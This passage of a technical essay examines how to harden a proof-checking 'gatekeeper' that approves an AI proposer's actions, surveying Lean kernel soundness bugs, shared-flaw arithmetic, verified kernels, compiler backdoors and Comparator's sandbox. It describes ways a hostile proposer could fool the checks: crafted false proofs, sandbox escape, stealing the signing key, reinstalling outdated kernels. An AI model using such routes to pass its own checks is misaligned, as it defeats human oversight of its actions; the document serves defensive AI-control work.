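| 14806: equality results that depended on earlier tests | Accepted | Refused | Later test: refused |
| 14807: data extracted from a proof | Accepted | Accepted; later test: refused | Developers believe it lacked the bug; later test: refused |
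| 14838: memory fault in the runtime | Accepted, on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | Unaffected | No published result |

Bug 14484 provides little evidence about whether requiring checkers to agree helps. The attack described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) needs a program inside the kernel's own process, and a gatekeeper that checks export files separately doesn't allow that.

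Nanoda did help with the other bugs. It rejected both exploits of 14806, and de Moura writes that it caught all the mistakes Selsam found in his first search of the official kernel. Several of the summer's bugs affected Comparator users unless they also ran an external checker such as nanoda, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026).

But nanoda, though a separate implementation, accepted the bad proof in 14807, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) acknowledges. A gatekeeper that required only the official kernel and nanoda to agree would have released the action. The official kernel had been exposed to such attacks for several releases. A related bad proof got past versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*.

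Adding lean4lean would probably have stopped the proof in 14807, since Lean's developers believe it did not have that bug. The current version also rejects a later exploit of the same flaw in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"*. Lean4lean would have been little use against 14576 because Carneiro copied the official kernel's design for handling these data types, including the bug. A gatekeeper that ran all three checkers, with nanoda a week out of date, would probably have accepted the Collatz disproof.

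Nobody has published a result for lean4lean on 14838. The fault did not affect kernels that are not built on Lean's runtime, but lean4lean is a Lean program and uses that runtime, so it would be unwise to assume it was safe.

These results may make nanoda look more reliable than it is, because the people who found the bugs were mostly searching the official kernel. Nanoda has also had serious bugs, including one described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*. Nanoda was supposed to compare the computation rules in an export file with rules it had worked out itself, but it compared the file's rules with themselves. This check always passed, so a file could contain any rules, which allowed a proof of False.

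### The arithmetic of shared flaws

Suppose each checker has probability *q* = 0.3 of having a flaw the proposer can exploit on the day of an attack. This number is illustrative, because nobody has measured the real one. If the flaws are independent and the proposer can always combine them in a single proof, all *n* checkers fail with probability *q*ⁿ, which is 0.3³ = 0.027 for three checkers.

Now suppose there is also a probability *s* = 0.05, again only illustrative, that all the checkers share a flaw. The proposer succeeds if they share one, or if they don't but each has a separate flaw. For three checkers the total is

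*s + (1 − s)q³ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.027 ≈ 0.076.*

| Number of checkers | No shared flaw | Shared flaw with probability 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.050 |

Adding checkers never brings the total risk below *s*. The second and third checkers reduce it a lot, but going from five to ten has almost no effect. With three checkers, halving *s* lowers the total from 0.076 to 0.051, and halving *q* in every checker lowers it to 0.053. So making the checkers less alike in one important respect can reduce the risk as much as halving the separate flaws in all of them.

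The formula overstates the risk because many pairs of flaws cannot be combined in one proof, but it also understates it by ignoring flaws that only some of the checkers share. In the table of Lean bugs, the official kernel shared one bug with lean4lean and another with nanoda. An attacker with a flaw that works on two of three checkers needs only one more flaw, for the third.

Operators who are tired of wrong refusals may want to accept a proof when at least two of three checkers agree. If the proposer can fool each checker with probability 0.3 and the checkers' flaws are independent, it can then fool the gatekeeper with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. This is eight times the probability when all three must agree, and not much better than the 0.3 for a single checker.

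### Knight and Leveson's experiment

N-version programming was developed long before anyone thought of using it against AI. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a vote on the results. The most optimistic estimates of the method's reliability multiplied the programs' failure rates together, which is valid only if the programs fail independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked separately, in Pascal, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.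 Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Most of the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 130 joint failures. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with very high statistical confidence.

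Programs written without any copying can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program gets a hard input wrong with probability 0.1, and no program gets an easy one wrong. Two programs then both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000. Each program alone fails on one input in 1,000, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on only one in a million, a hundredth as many. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985), by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, sets out the theory.

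Critics, including Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, objected that the experiment did not represent the method properly. They said that a more disciplined process, with more experienced programmers and better testing, would have removed many of the faults behind the joint failures. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that extra versions were useless. More careful teams might have had fewer joint failures, but that would not make the failures independent, and anyone who wants to multiply failure rates needs evidence of independence.

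The gatekeeper requires all its checkers to agree, which is stricter than a majority vote. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, no more than eight programs failed on any of the million inputs, so any group of nine would always have included at least one correct program. But they chose the inputs at random, and a proposer that can test privately would look for inputs on which all the checkers fail.

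### Choosing checkers that fail differently

Avoiding ported code is the simplest precaution. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as "not really an independent implementation" because it derives from the official C++ kernel, and says the two probably share bugs. The port is still useful, since it seems to have escaped 14807, but less so than a separately designed checker. A long list of checkers can also overstate how many are independent. The Arena's list for 14576 includes three versions of the official kernel, and the description of kiota says it is not a modified copy of nanoda.

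Writing a kernel in a different programming language helps only against some flaws. It protects against faults in a particular compiler, runtime or library, which is why nanoda escaped 14838. But kernels in different languages can still call the same library. Lean uses one called GMP for large-number arithmetic, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) warns that GMP versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean produce unsound results. Two kernels that call the same old version of GMP would share those bugs even if they had nothing else in common.

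But using different programming languages does not stop programmers from misunderstanding the same rule. In *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (1990), Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson studied the faults in the 27 programs and concluded that writing the versions in different languages would not have reduced the joint failures much.

Using checkers with different algorithms addresses more of the problem. Bug 14806 came from a shortcut the official kernel used to compare terms faster. A second checker that compares the terms afresh each time can't make that mistake, although it may be slower. The gatekeeper can also choose checkers that rely on different parts of the input, since a single false entry in an export file can mislead every checker that relies on it. Some of the information in the file could be calculated by the checker itself, such as the computation rules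 that led nanoda into error. According to Lean Kernel Arena, kiota calculates some of these items instead of trusting the file.

All of these checkers implement Lean's logic. If its rules were inconsistent, every correct checker would accept a proof of False. De Moura stresses that 14576 was an implementation bug, not a hole in the theory. To guard against such a hole, the gatekeeper could require one proof in Lean and another in a system with a different logic, such as Isabelle/HOL. The statement about the tank's pressure uses only simple arithmetic and would be easy to write in both.

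A second logic would add a good deal of work, because the proposer has to find two proofs, and people have to write the specification twice and make sure that both versions mean the same thing. It also helps an attacker in one way, because the attacker can design a separate bad proof for each kernel. When all the checkers read the same file, the attacker has to combine flaws so that the same bad step gets past every checker. In the earlier arithmetic, a second logic reduces *s* but makes the separate flaws easier to use.

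A sensible starting point for a gatekeeper built on Lean would be up-to-date versions of the official kernel and nanoda, plus a third checker derived from neither. A second logic seems worth adding mainly for actions that are rare and very harmful, where the delay and extra specification matter less.

### The checks on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, completed the first proof in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents wrote a version of the proof in Lean in about eleven days in August 2026.

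The version checked that month has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of code, not counting Mathlib, the existing library of Lean mathematics it builds on. The only Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the final theorem. The agents usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones early. But agents that run on the same model are likely to share some mistakes, much as two ported kernels do.

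As with the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, confidence in the result depends on the checkers. Anthropic reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no placeholders, and it lists two independent external checkers, Comparator and nanoda. By default, Comparator uses the official kernel to check the proof. Unless Anthropic changed this setting, the two checks relied on two kernels, the official one and nanoda. Both accepted the whole proof, so requiring them to agree did not cause a wrong rejection, even for a proof this large.

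The agents finished on 17 August. Four days later, Lean's developers released the repair for 14807, the flaw that had let a bad proof past both of these kernels. If Anthropic ran its checks before the repairs, agreement between the two kernels could not rule out an exploit of that flaw. There is no sign that the Fermat proof contains one. The theorem is true, and the known exploits needed deliberately constructed input. Anyone worried can run the repaired kernels on the published proof. Rechecking is much less useful to a gatekeeper, which may already have opened the valve by the time a repair arrives.

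## Proving the checker correct down to the running program

A gatekeeper's builders need to remove flaws from the checker before they install it. They can make its kernel small enough to read in full and prove that the kernel accepts only valid proofs. Both are easier if the kernel does less.

### How much to put in the kernel

Metamath's checker does little except substitution. A proof names a stored theorem and gives an expression for each of its variables. The checker substitutes the expressions, then confirms that the result matches and that variables required to stay distinct are still distinct. *Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2019) counts 17 Metamath verifiers in almost as many programming languages, so a gatekeeper that requires several checkers to agree has many available.

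This simplicity moves some of the risk into the file of axioms. Metamath treats definitions as axioms and expressions as strings of symbols. Suppose ⊥ stands for a false statement and somebody leaves the parentheses out of the grammar for "implies". The string ⊥ → ⊥ → ⊥ could then mean ⊥ → (⊥ → ⊥), which is true, or (⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥, which is false. Both readings are the same string to the checker, so a proof of the true one also proves the false one. Metamath's main library has an unambiguous grammar, but people had to establish that separately.

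HOL Light and Isabelle follow a design that Robin Milner devised in the 1970s for the LCF system. The kernel defines a data type called "theorem" and a set of functions that implement the rules of logic. Other code can call these functions in any order, but it has no other way to create a theorem.

The kernel therefore depends partly on its programming language to protect theorems from tampering. HOL Light is written in OCaml, which has features that let programs bypass its type system. OCaml also used to let programs change strings in place, so code outside the kernel could alter a constant's name inside a finished theorem. Later versions made strings immutable by default.

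Rocq and Lean have dependent types, which can mention values, as in "a list of exactly *n* pressure readings". To decide whether a list of 2 + 3 readings fits where a function expects 5, the kernel has to calculate. This calculation has to be limited. Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, points out in *Why not just use Lean?* (2026) that these systems treat lists of length *N* + 1 and 1 + *N* as different types, because calculation alone doesn't turn one expression into the other. Even this limited test takes a lot of computing, so developers add shortcuts, one of which caused bug 14806 in Lean.

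| System | Approximate size of the kernel | What the kernel handles | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath | 300 to 350 lines of Python | Substitution, distinct variables | The logic itself, grammar, safety of definitions |
| HOL Light | 500 lines of OCaml | Ten basic rules, simple definitions | Data types, recursion, almost all calculation |
| Isabelle | Several thousand lines of Standard ML | Rules of a general logic in which users state others | Data types, recursion |
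| Lean | Several thousand lines of C++ | Data types, comparison by calculation, large-number arithmetic | Translation of recursive functions into simpler terms |
| Rocq | Larger again, in OCaml | Much the same, plus termination of recursive functions, modules and fast evaluators | Tactics and elaboration |

### Paulson's objection and Lean's answer

The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture prompted Paulson to argue, in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), that Lean and similar systems put far too much in the kernel. He blames proof objects, the complete records of proofs that Lean and Rocq store so that another program can check them. He compares storing them to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. In the Collatz case, Lean's kernel accepted the false proof, and so did nanoda, the second checker. Paulson traces the failure to proof objects, because only systems that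 store them seem to need everything in the kernel.

The usual argument for proof objects is the de Bruijn criterion, which says that a proof assistant should produce proofs that a small separate program can check. Paulson's *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) presents LCF as an alternative. In LCF, only the inference rules can create a theorem, so the system has checked each step by the time the theorem exists and can discard the record of the proof.

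Paulson also objects to assuming what could be derived. He quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what we want has "the advantages of theft over honest toil". When a user of Isabelle/HOL declares a data type, code outside the kernel builds it from existing types and derives its properties by the ordinary rules. A mistake in that code usually makes a proof fail. In Lean, the kernel itself generates the rules for a new type from its declaration, so a mistake there can allow a proof of False.

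De Moura's point that the Collatz bug was in the code and not in Lean's logic only partly answers Paulson, who objects that so much critical code leaves room for mistakes. A 2022 discussion in the *Zulip Chat Archive* contains a more direct reply. Somebody asked why Lean needs general rules for data types if a few basic types can represent all the others. A contributor replied that the kernel handles the basic types with the same general rules, so anyone who trusts the rules for those types has already accepted the theory and may as well use it. He added that automatically building complicated types from simple ones had caused its own problems in Lean 3.

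For a gatekeeper, Paulson's argument against proof objects is weaker than his argument against large kernels. Checking in the LCF style means running the proposer's program alongside the kernel, while a proof object is plain data that a separate checker can read. Paulson also wrote in July that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Within a month, the independent checker nanoda had rejected several exploits that the official kernel had accepted, although nanoda hadn't discovered the flaws behind them.

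His point about size has held up better. The year's worst Lean bugs were in the code that handles nested data types, compares terms by calculation, and extracts data from proofs. HOL Light's kernel does none of these. A gatekeeper can have both a small kernel and proof objects, since HOL Light can record its steps in a file for another program to check.

### Candle, from the logic to the machine code

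Candle is a reimplementation of HOL Light with a proof that covers the program's machine code. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025) report proving that every fact the machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic HOL Light uses. They did the proof in HOL4, another proof assistant of the LCF family.

The proof starts by defining what statements mean. Each type stands for a set, and each statement is true or false once its symbols are given meanings. A rule of logic is sound if true premises always give a true conclusion. The proof shows that every rule is sound and that the permitted kinds of definition cannot introduce a contradiction.

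The next part of the proof shows that the kernel's functions correctly implement the logic's rules, since code can get a sound rule wrong. For example, the statement "for every *x*, there is a *y* different from *x*" is true of whole numbers, and the logic allows us to replace *x* with any expression. If careless code replaces *x* with *y*, the result is "there is a *y* different from *y*", which is false, because the inner "there is" has captured the new *y*. Correct code renames the inner variable first. The kernel also has to keep a record of the constants it has defined, because a user who could define *c* as 0 and later as 1 could prove 0 = 1.

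Users of Candle write programs that call the kernel, so the proof must also show that no such program can fabricate a theorem. HOL Light relies on OCaml to prevent this. Candle uses CakeML, another language in the ML family, which has an exact mathematical definition and a compiler proved correct. That makes it possible to prove that the barrier around the kernel holds for every program a user could type in. This matters for a gatekeeper because the proposer may write programs solely to get past the barrier.

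The compiler's proof covers the last stage by guaranteeing that the machine code behaves as the CakeML program should, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory. If the gatekeeper treats an early stop as a refusal, the only effect is lost output. Candle runs the CakeML compiler internally to compile each piece of user code as it arrives, so the guarantee also covers code written after the proof was finished.

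The guarantee still depends on several assumptions. HOL4 must have checked the proof correctly, the mathematical description of the processor's instructions must match the chip, and the operating system must load the program intact and pass its input and output on correctly. The proof also assumes, without verifying it, that the small amount of C code connecting CakeML programs to the operating system behaves as specified. Finally, it needs an assumption about sets, as any proof of this kind does because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

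The guarantee covers only the facts that the kernel exports. A submitted program can print "the pressure stays below 10 bar" as ordinary text, so the gatekeeper must ignore any other output. HOL Light also lets users add axioms, and correctly applied rules can derive a false conclusion from a false axiom, so the gatekeeper must check the list of axioms, as it would with Lean.

### Metamath Zero and lean4lean

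Mario Carneiro began two projects with the same aim for other systems. Metamath Zero keeps Metamath's simplicity but represents expressions as trees, so the two readings of ⊥ → ⊥ → ⊥ are different objects. Its verifier reads the axioms and the theorems to prove from a short specification file that people can understand, and the proofs from a binary file. Carneiro treats the binary file as if an attacker had written it and wants to show that no such file can make the verifier misbehave or overwrite its own memory.

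Metamath Zero's verifier runs as a separate process and does nothing else, so a proof that it is correct doesn't have to cover other code. When a kernel is part of a larger C++ program, a memory error anywhere in that program can corrupt it. The verifier checked a translation of Metamath's main library, more than 34,000 proofs, in about 195 milliseconds.

Carneiro also described how far down a proof of correctness could go, from a mathematical description of the code to the code itself, the machine code, the chip's logic gates or even the manufacturing process. He chose machine code for ordinary Intel-compatible processors running Linux. Going deeper would tie the proof to a single chip design, and most manufacturers keep their designs secret. In 2019 he was still working on the proof. Without that proof, Metamath Zero is a small and very fast checker with an exact specification, but it doesn't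 offer Candle's guarantee.

The lean4lean project is harder because Lean's logic is more complicated. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a complete checker that can handle all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Carneiro wrote the checker in Lean, so he can also prove things about it in Lean. He formally defined Lean's typing rules and proved some of their basic properties, but others remained conjectures.

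One of these is unique typing, the claim that if a term has two types, the types are equal. A checker works out one type for a term and compares it with the expected type, so a proof that the checker is correct relies on this property in some form. Carneiro published a proof of unique typing in earlier work, then found a mistake in it. The proof sorted typing derivations into levels and worked up from the lowest. When one derivation used a term from another, the argument required the result to stay at the higher of their two levels, but the levels can add up. Combining levels 2 and 3 can give level 5, which the argument has not yet covered. His proof that Lean's logic is consistent could avoid this gap by another method, but the correctness proof for the checker could not.

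The larger gap concerned inductive types, Lean's general mechanism for data types. According to de Moura, the consistency proof did not yet cover them in August 2026. The Collatz bug that lean4lean had copied from the official kernel was in this unproved part. De Moura says that anyone trying to finish the verification would have found the bug. That is probably right, because a missing check leaves a step in the proof that nobody can complete. Until the verification was finished, lean4lean was only as safe in this area as the code it came from. Even the theory was still a research topic. *Nested Inductive Types* (Lamiaux, Forster and colleagues, 2025) set out to justify nested types for Lean and Rocq.

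### Translating difficult declarations into simpler ones

Removing nested types before they reach the kernel avoids the need to prove that the kernel handles every one of them correctly. Suppose a tree is a node that holds a list of smaller trees. This type is nested because "tree" appears inside "list of". An equivalent declaration defines two types together, tree and tree-list. A tree holds a tree-list, and a tree-list is either empty or a tree followed by another tree-list.

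Lean's kernel already does this kind of translation internally, as *The Secret Life of Inductive Types* explains, and the Collatz bug was in that step.

The lean-inductive-models project takes the translation approach, in which a program outside the kernel writes the simpler declaration, defines the original type's operations in terms of it, and proves that they obey the expected rules. A kernel that doesn't support nested types then checks the whole result. If the translator makes a mistake, the proofs normally fail. Nobody has to prove the translator correct for every declaration, because the kernel checks each result. An SMT solver that supplies a certificate with its answer gives the same protection.

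Translating nested types this way is slower and less convenient. Some equalities that the larger kernel establishes by calculation may now need explicit proofs, which make the file longer. Lean 3 used this approach, and a contributor to a 2024 discussion in the *Zulip Chat Archive* thought performance was the main reason its developers had dropped it. One nested type in that discussion seemed to send Lean 3 into an endless loop. In a gatekeeper, such a loop would end in a refusal at the time limit. People also have to confirm that the translated definitions in the specification still mean what they intended, since a valid proof about the wrong type is useless.

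Many gatekeepers can avoid the problem. A certificate about the tank's pressure doesn't need to declare a nested type, so the gatekeeper can reject any certificate that does.

### A proved kernel for Lean, and Gödel's limit

De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced on 15 October that Lean 4.35.0 includes con-leche, a kernel that Anthropic's Claude models wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that any collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which is a choice of sets that makes the whole collection true. No sets can make False true, so con-leche's algorithm can never accept a proof of False. Con-leche accepts all of Mathlib, so the theorem has to cover the data types in that library. It also executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib, so the extra assurance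 doesn't slow checking.

De Moura says this rules out programming mistakes in the kernel as a class. The claim depends on the official Lean kernel, which checked the proof. That kernel has had several soundness bugs this year, and an AI system wrote the proof. There is no sign that the proof is wrong, but anyone who relies on con-leche should recheck it with kernels that share little code with the official one.

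The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved his second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of axioms can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. So any proof that a checker never accepts a false statement in such a logic has to assume something the logic itself can't prove.

In *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, used it to prove that its own logic is consistent if the axiom that an infinite set exists is left out. To prove the full logic consistent, he had to add an axiom that provides a larger universe of sets. Candle's proof in HOL4 makes an assumption about sets for the same reason. For Lean, Carneiro used the standard axioms of set theory plus any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinities so large that the sets below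 each one form a model of set theory.

In practice this matters very little. A century of intensive use has given no sign that set theory is inconsistent, and most of modern mathematics would lose its usual foundation if it were. The bugs that people and AI systems found in Lean this summer were mistakes in code. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent us from proving that code follows a given set of rules, because that claim doesn't depend on whether the rules are consistent. Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would give little reassurance, because an inconsistent system can prove the same thing.

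Consistency alone is also too weak a guarantee for a gatekeeper. If we add the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" to arithmetic, Gödel's theorem implies that the resulting system is still consistent, even though it proves a false statement about whole numbers. A model in which numbers behave normally rules this out, so it gives a stronger guarantee than a proof of consistency alone.

The limit does matter when a gatekeeper has to approve its own upgrades. If the specification requires a proof, in the current logic, that a new checker never accepts anything false, the gatekeeper must refuse every new checker that uses the full current logic, because no such proof exists. A better requirement is that the new checker accepts only what the current rules allow. A proposer can prove this without extra assumptions, and people can then trust the new checker as much as they already trust the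 rules.

### Is the running program the one somebody proved?

The proof about con-leche covers its Lean source code. The machine runs the compiled program together with Lean's runtime, and de Moura acknowledges that either could contain a bug. A proof about source code misses bugs like 14838, the memory fault in Lean's runtime.

Lean's developers responded with a second kernel, con-ron. Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. A gatekeeper that requires both kernels to agree is safe from a bug in only one of the two compilers and runtimes. It gets much less protection from a mistake in the consistency proof, because both kernels depend on it.

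Candle avoids the problem by using a verified compiler. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, instead use an ordinary compiler and then prove that the machine code it produced matches the source. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* reports a proof of correctness for the machine code on RISC-V, the first 64-bit processor architecture for which anyone had achieved this. Each release needs a new proof, but the compiler does not have to be trusted.

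An attacker could also tamper with the compiler. Ken Thompson, who helped create Unix, described such an attack in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), his Turing Award lecture. He altered a C compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and added a hidden way in when compiling it. He also made the compiler recognise its own source code and add both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete the alterations from the source. Anyone who read the source of the compiler or the login program would find nothing wrong, but each new compiler would still carry the attack.

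A compiler altered in this way could detect when it is compiling a proof checker and produce a program that accepts certain false certificates. A proof that the checker's source is correct would still be valid, but it would not rule out this attack. Lean is vulnerable in principle because its compiler is written mostly in Lean, so each version is built with an earlier one.

David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, a test for this attack, and described it fully in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The test needs the suspect compiler's source code and a second compiler of unrelated origin. The simplest version works as follows.

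1. Compile the source with the suspect compiler and confirm that this reproduces the suspect compiler exactly. If it doesn't, the source or the settings are wrong, or the compiler's output varies from run to run.
2. Compile the same source with the unrelated compiler. The result will have different bytes from the suspect compiler, because another compiler produced it, but it should behave in the same way.
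3. Use this new compiler to compile the source once more.
4. Compare the final result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The compilers used in steps 1 and 3 are supposed to be the same program in different machine code, so they should produce identical output from the same source. If the suspect compiler contains a hidden alteration and the unrelated one doesn't, the program from step 3 will lack the alteration and the comparison will fail.

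The unrelated compiler can be slow and can even contain an attack, as long as the attack does not affect this compilation. Wheeler formally proved that the method works and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, which the test exposed. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so people still have to check the source for malicious code.

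For Rust, mrustc, a separate compiler written in C++, can serve as the unrelated compiler. Lean has no second compiler in general use, so someone would have to write one before anyone could apply the test. Writing it could take much less effort with AI, but neither the gatekeeper's own proposer nor a copy of it should do it.

Even with an honest compiler, the published checker may not come from the published source. With a reproducible build, anyone who has the same source, tools and instructions can produce an identical copy of the program. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as recording the time, a folder name or the order in which the computer listed the files. Once developers remove these differences, several organisations can build the checker separately and each publish a short fingerprint of the result. The gatekeeper's operators install the checker only if all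 the fingerprints match, so an attacker who alters it on one build machine causes a visible mismatch. But if every organisation uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all produce the same corrupted checker, so reproducible builds still need Wheeler's test or a verified compiler.

A digital signature on a release shows that someone with the developers' private key approved those exact bytes. It protects the file on its way to the operators but gives no evidence that the bytes match the source. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code while the company was building its software, and the company then signed the result and sent it to thousands of customers. Rebuilding the software independently from its source could have revealed the added code.

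Signatures also stay valid after somebody finds a flaw in the signed code. A signed copy of a kernel from before the Collatz repair is still authentic, and a proposer that got the operators to reinstall it could submit a false proof already known to pass. The gatekeeper's update procedure should therefore refuse any version older than the latest security repair, even if the signature is genuine.

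## Securing the path from the submitted file to the checker

A correct kernel guarantees only that the terms it reads form a valid proof of the statement it reads. The software on either side of the kernel determines whether that statement is the one the gatekeeper asked about and whether the plant will carry out the action the statement describes.

Four pieces of software besides the kernel handle a Lean submission. The parser splits the text into symbols, using a grammar that the submitted file can extend with its own notation. The elaborator runs the file's tactics, which can do anything a program can do. Lean's manual warns that building a malicious library without protection can compromise the whole machine. If that happens, no later check can be trusted. The elaborator's output goes into a compiled file, which the loader maps directly into memory. The loader follows the memory addresses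 in the file without checking that they are valid. The language runtime, on which the official kernel also runs, allocates memory and does large-number arithmetic.

In the tank example, code that runs during elaboration could open the specification on disk and change the limit from 10 bar to 100. The kernel would then correctly accept a proof of a useless theorem.

An older edition of the Lean manual reserved Comparator, the tool that compares a solution with a trusted challenge, for high-risk cases such as competitions with large prizes. The current edition recommends it whenever a proof might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

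### How Comparator handles a hostile proof

Comparator starts from the challenge file, which the proposer can't change. The gatekeeper would write a new challenge file for each request to open the tank's valve.

Comparator then builds the challenge inside a sandbox called landrun. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, a program in this sandbox can read the entire file system but can write only to the project's build folder and to /dev, the folder through which Linux programs reach devices. It has no network access. Comparator later builds the proposer's solution under the same restrictions. The proposer's code is supposed to run only at this stage.

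After each build, a separate sandboxed program loads the compiled file and writes its definitions and proofs to an export file. A hostile compiled file might let an attacker take over this program, but the program can only produce text, and later steps check that text.

Comparator next compares the two exports. The theorem's statement must be the same in both, and so must every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly. Otherwise the solution could define the rate at which pressure rises as zero and prove a theorem that only looks identical. The comparison always includes the basic definitions that the kernel treats specially.

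Comparator then checks the axioms. It traces everything the proof relies on and rejects any axiom that the configuration doesn't list. Without this check, a proposer could assume the theorem as an axiom.

The official kernel checks the solution's declarations only after that, with nanoda as an optional second kernel. The official kernel runs inside Comparator's process, outside the sandbox. Reservoir argues that this should be safe because the worst outcome is a wrong acceptance, and an exploit that caused one would work just as well in a separate process.

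That argument is weaker for a gatekeeper. A memory fault in the kernel or runtime might let a crafted file take control of the process and anything it can reach. This could release any number of bad actions, whereas a single wrong acceptance releases only one. The gatekeeper should therefore run the kernel in a process that can only return a verdict. Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, wanted to do this but wrote in January that Lean's memory management made it difficult.

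### What Comparator assumes

Reservoir lists six assumptions behind Comparator's guarantee.

| Assumption | What can go wrong if it is false |
|---|---|
| The challenge's imports and the build configuration are trustworthy | An imported file gives "pressure" the wrong meaning, and the two exports agree on the wrong theorem |
| Nobody has already compiled the solution, or any other hostile file, in the same environment | Code from the earlier run has rewritten the challenge |
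| The sandbox and exporter are installed where Comparator looks for them | The check can't run, or it runs an impostor program with the same name |
| The sandbox works, and the solution can't escape from it | The proposer's code alters the challenge, Comparator or the verdict |
| The official kernel is correct, or at least one kernel is when nanoda also runs | A false theorem passes |
| Comparator doesn't run from a privileged account | Code that escapes the sandbox can control the whole machine |

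People could easily break the second assumption by accident. When a proof fails, an engineer may open it in an editor to find out why, and the editor runs the proof's code when it elaborates the proof. A gatekeeper should start every check from a fresh copy of its environment, and engineers should examine failed proofs on another machine.

Keeping the sandbox secure also takes maintenance. The recommended command for starting Comparator blocks one kind of connection between local programs because landrun has a known weakness there, which Linux 7.1 should fix, according to Reservoir. Anyone who starts Comparator with a simpler command loses this protection and sees no error. An evaluation project from Lean pins landrun, the exporter and Comparator to exact versions, partly because landrun's tagged releases up to 0.1.15 lack fixes that Comparator needs. These measures don't settle how far to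 trust the operating system beneath the sandbox.

The sandbox lets the build read everything on the disk. That may be harmless in a mathematics competition, but a gatekeeper's disk might hold the key that signs approvals, and the proposer's code could copy the key into its output. The key has to be stored somewhere the build can't read.

A gatekeeper can avoid much of this by refusing source code. The proposer elaborates its proof on its own machine and submits only the export file, so the gatekeeper never runs the proposer's code or loads its compiled files. The comparison, the axiom check and the kernel work as before. The proposer has to use the same versions of Lean and its libraries as the gatekeeper, but this is a small burden compared with the benefit of removing an elaborator and a sandbox from the trusted computing base.

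### Four defects outside the rules of the logic

In January 2026, Hanson published a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*. Code that ran during elaboration built an object in memory that Lean treated as a whole number, although it didn't represent one. The kernel compares whole numbers with fast built-in arithmetic, under which this object was neither greater than a certain number nor less than or equal to it.

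The fake proof passed lean4checker and SafeVerify because they recheck compiled files, which can hold a malformed object. It failed in Comparator, where the exporter had to write the object as digits. Reading those digits back gave an ordinary number, for which the proof didn't work. SafeVerify's developer published a repair within six hours. SafeVerify was already meant to ban a kind of definition that the fake proof needed, but it checked for such definitions only after a step that skipped them. It now runs that check before the step.

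Böving replied that whole numbers were a distraction. Anyone who can supply a compiled file can fill it with addresses that point to the wrong memory, and the kernel can't guard every address it follows. He saw no consistent defence except refusing to load such files.

Bug 14838 was in the runtime's memory management. Lean's *Reference Counting* explains that the runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so enough references could make it overflow and wrap round. The runtime could then free an object that the kernel was still using. The exploit needed 18 GB of free memory, probably to store the references. A signed 32-bit counter overflows at 2³¹, and that many eight-byte references take up about 17 GB.

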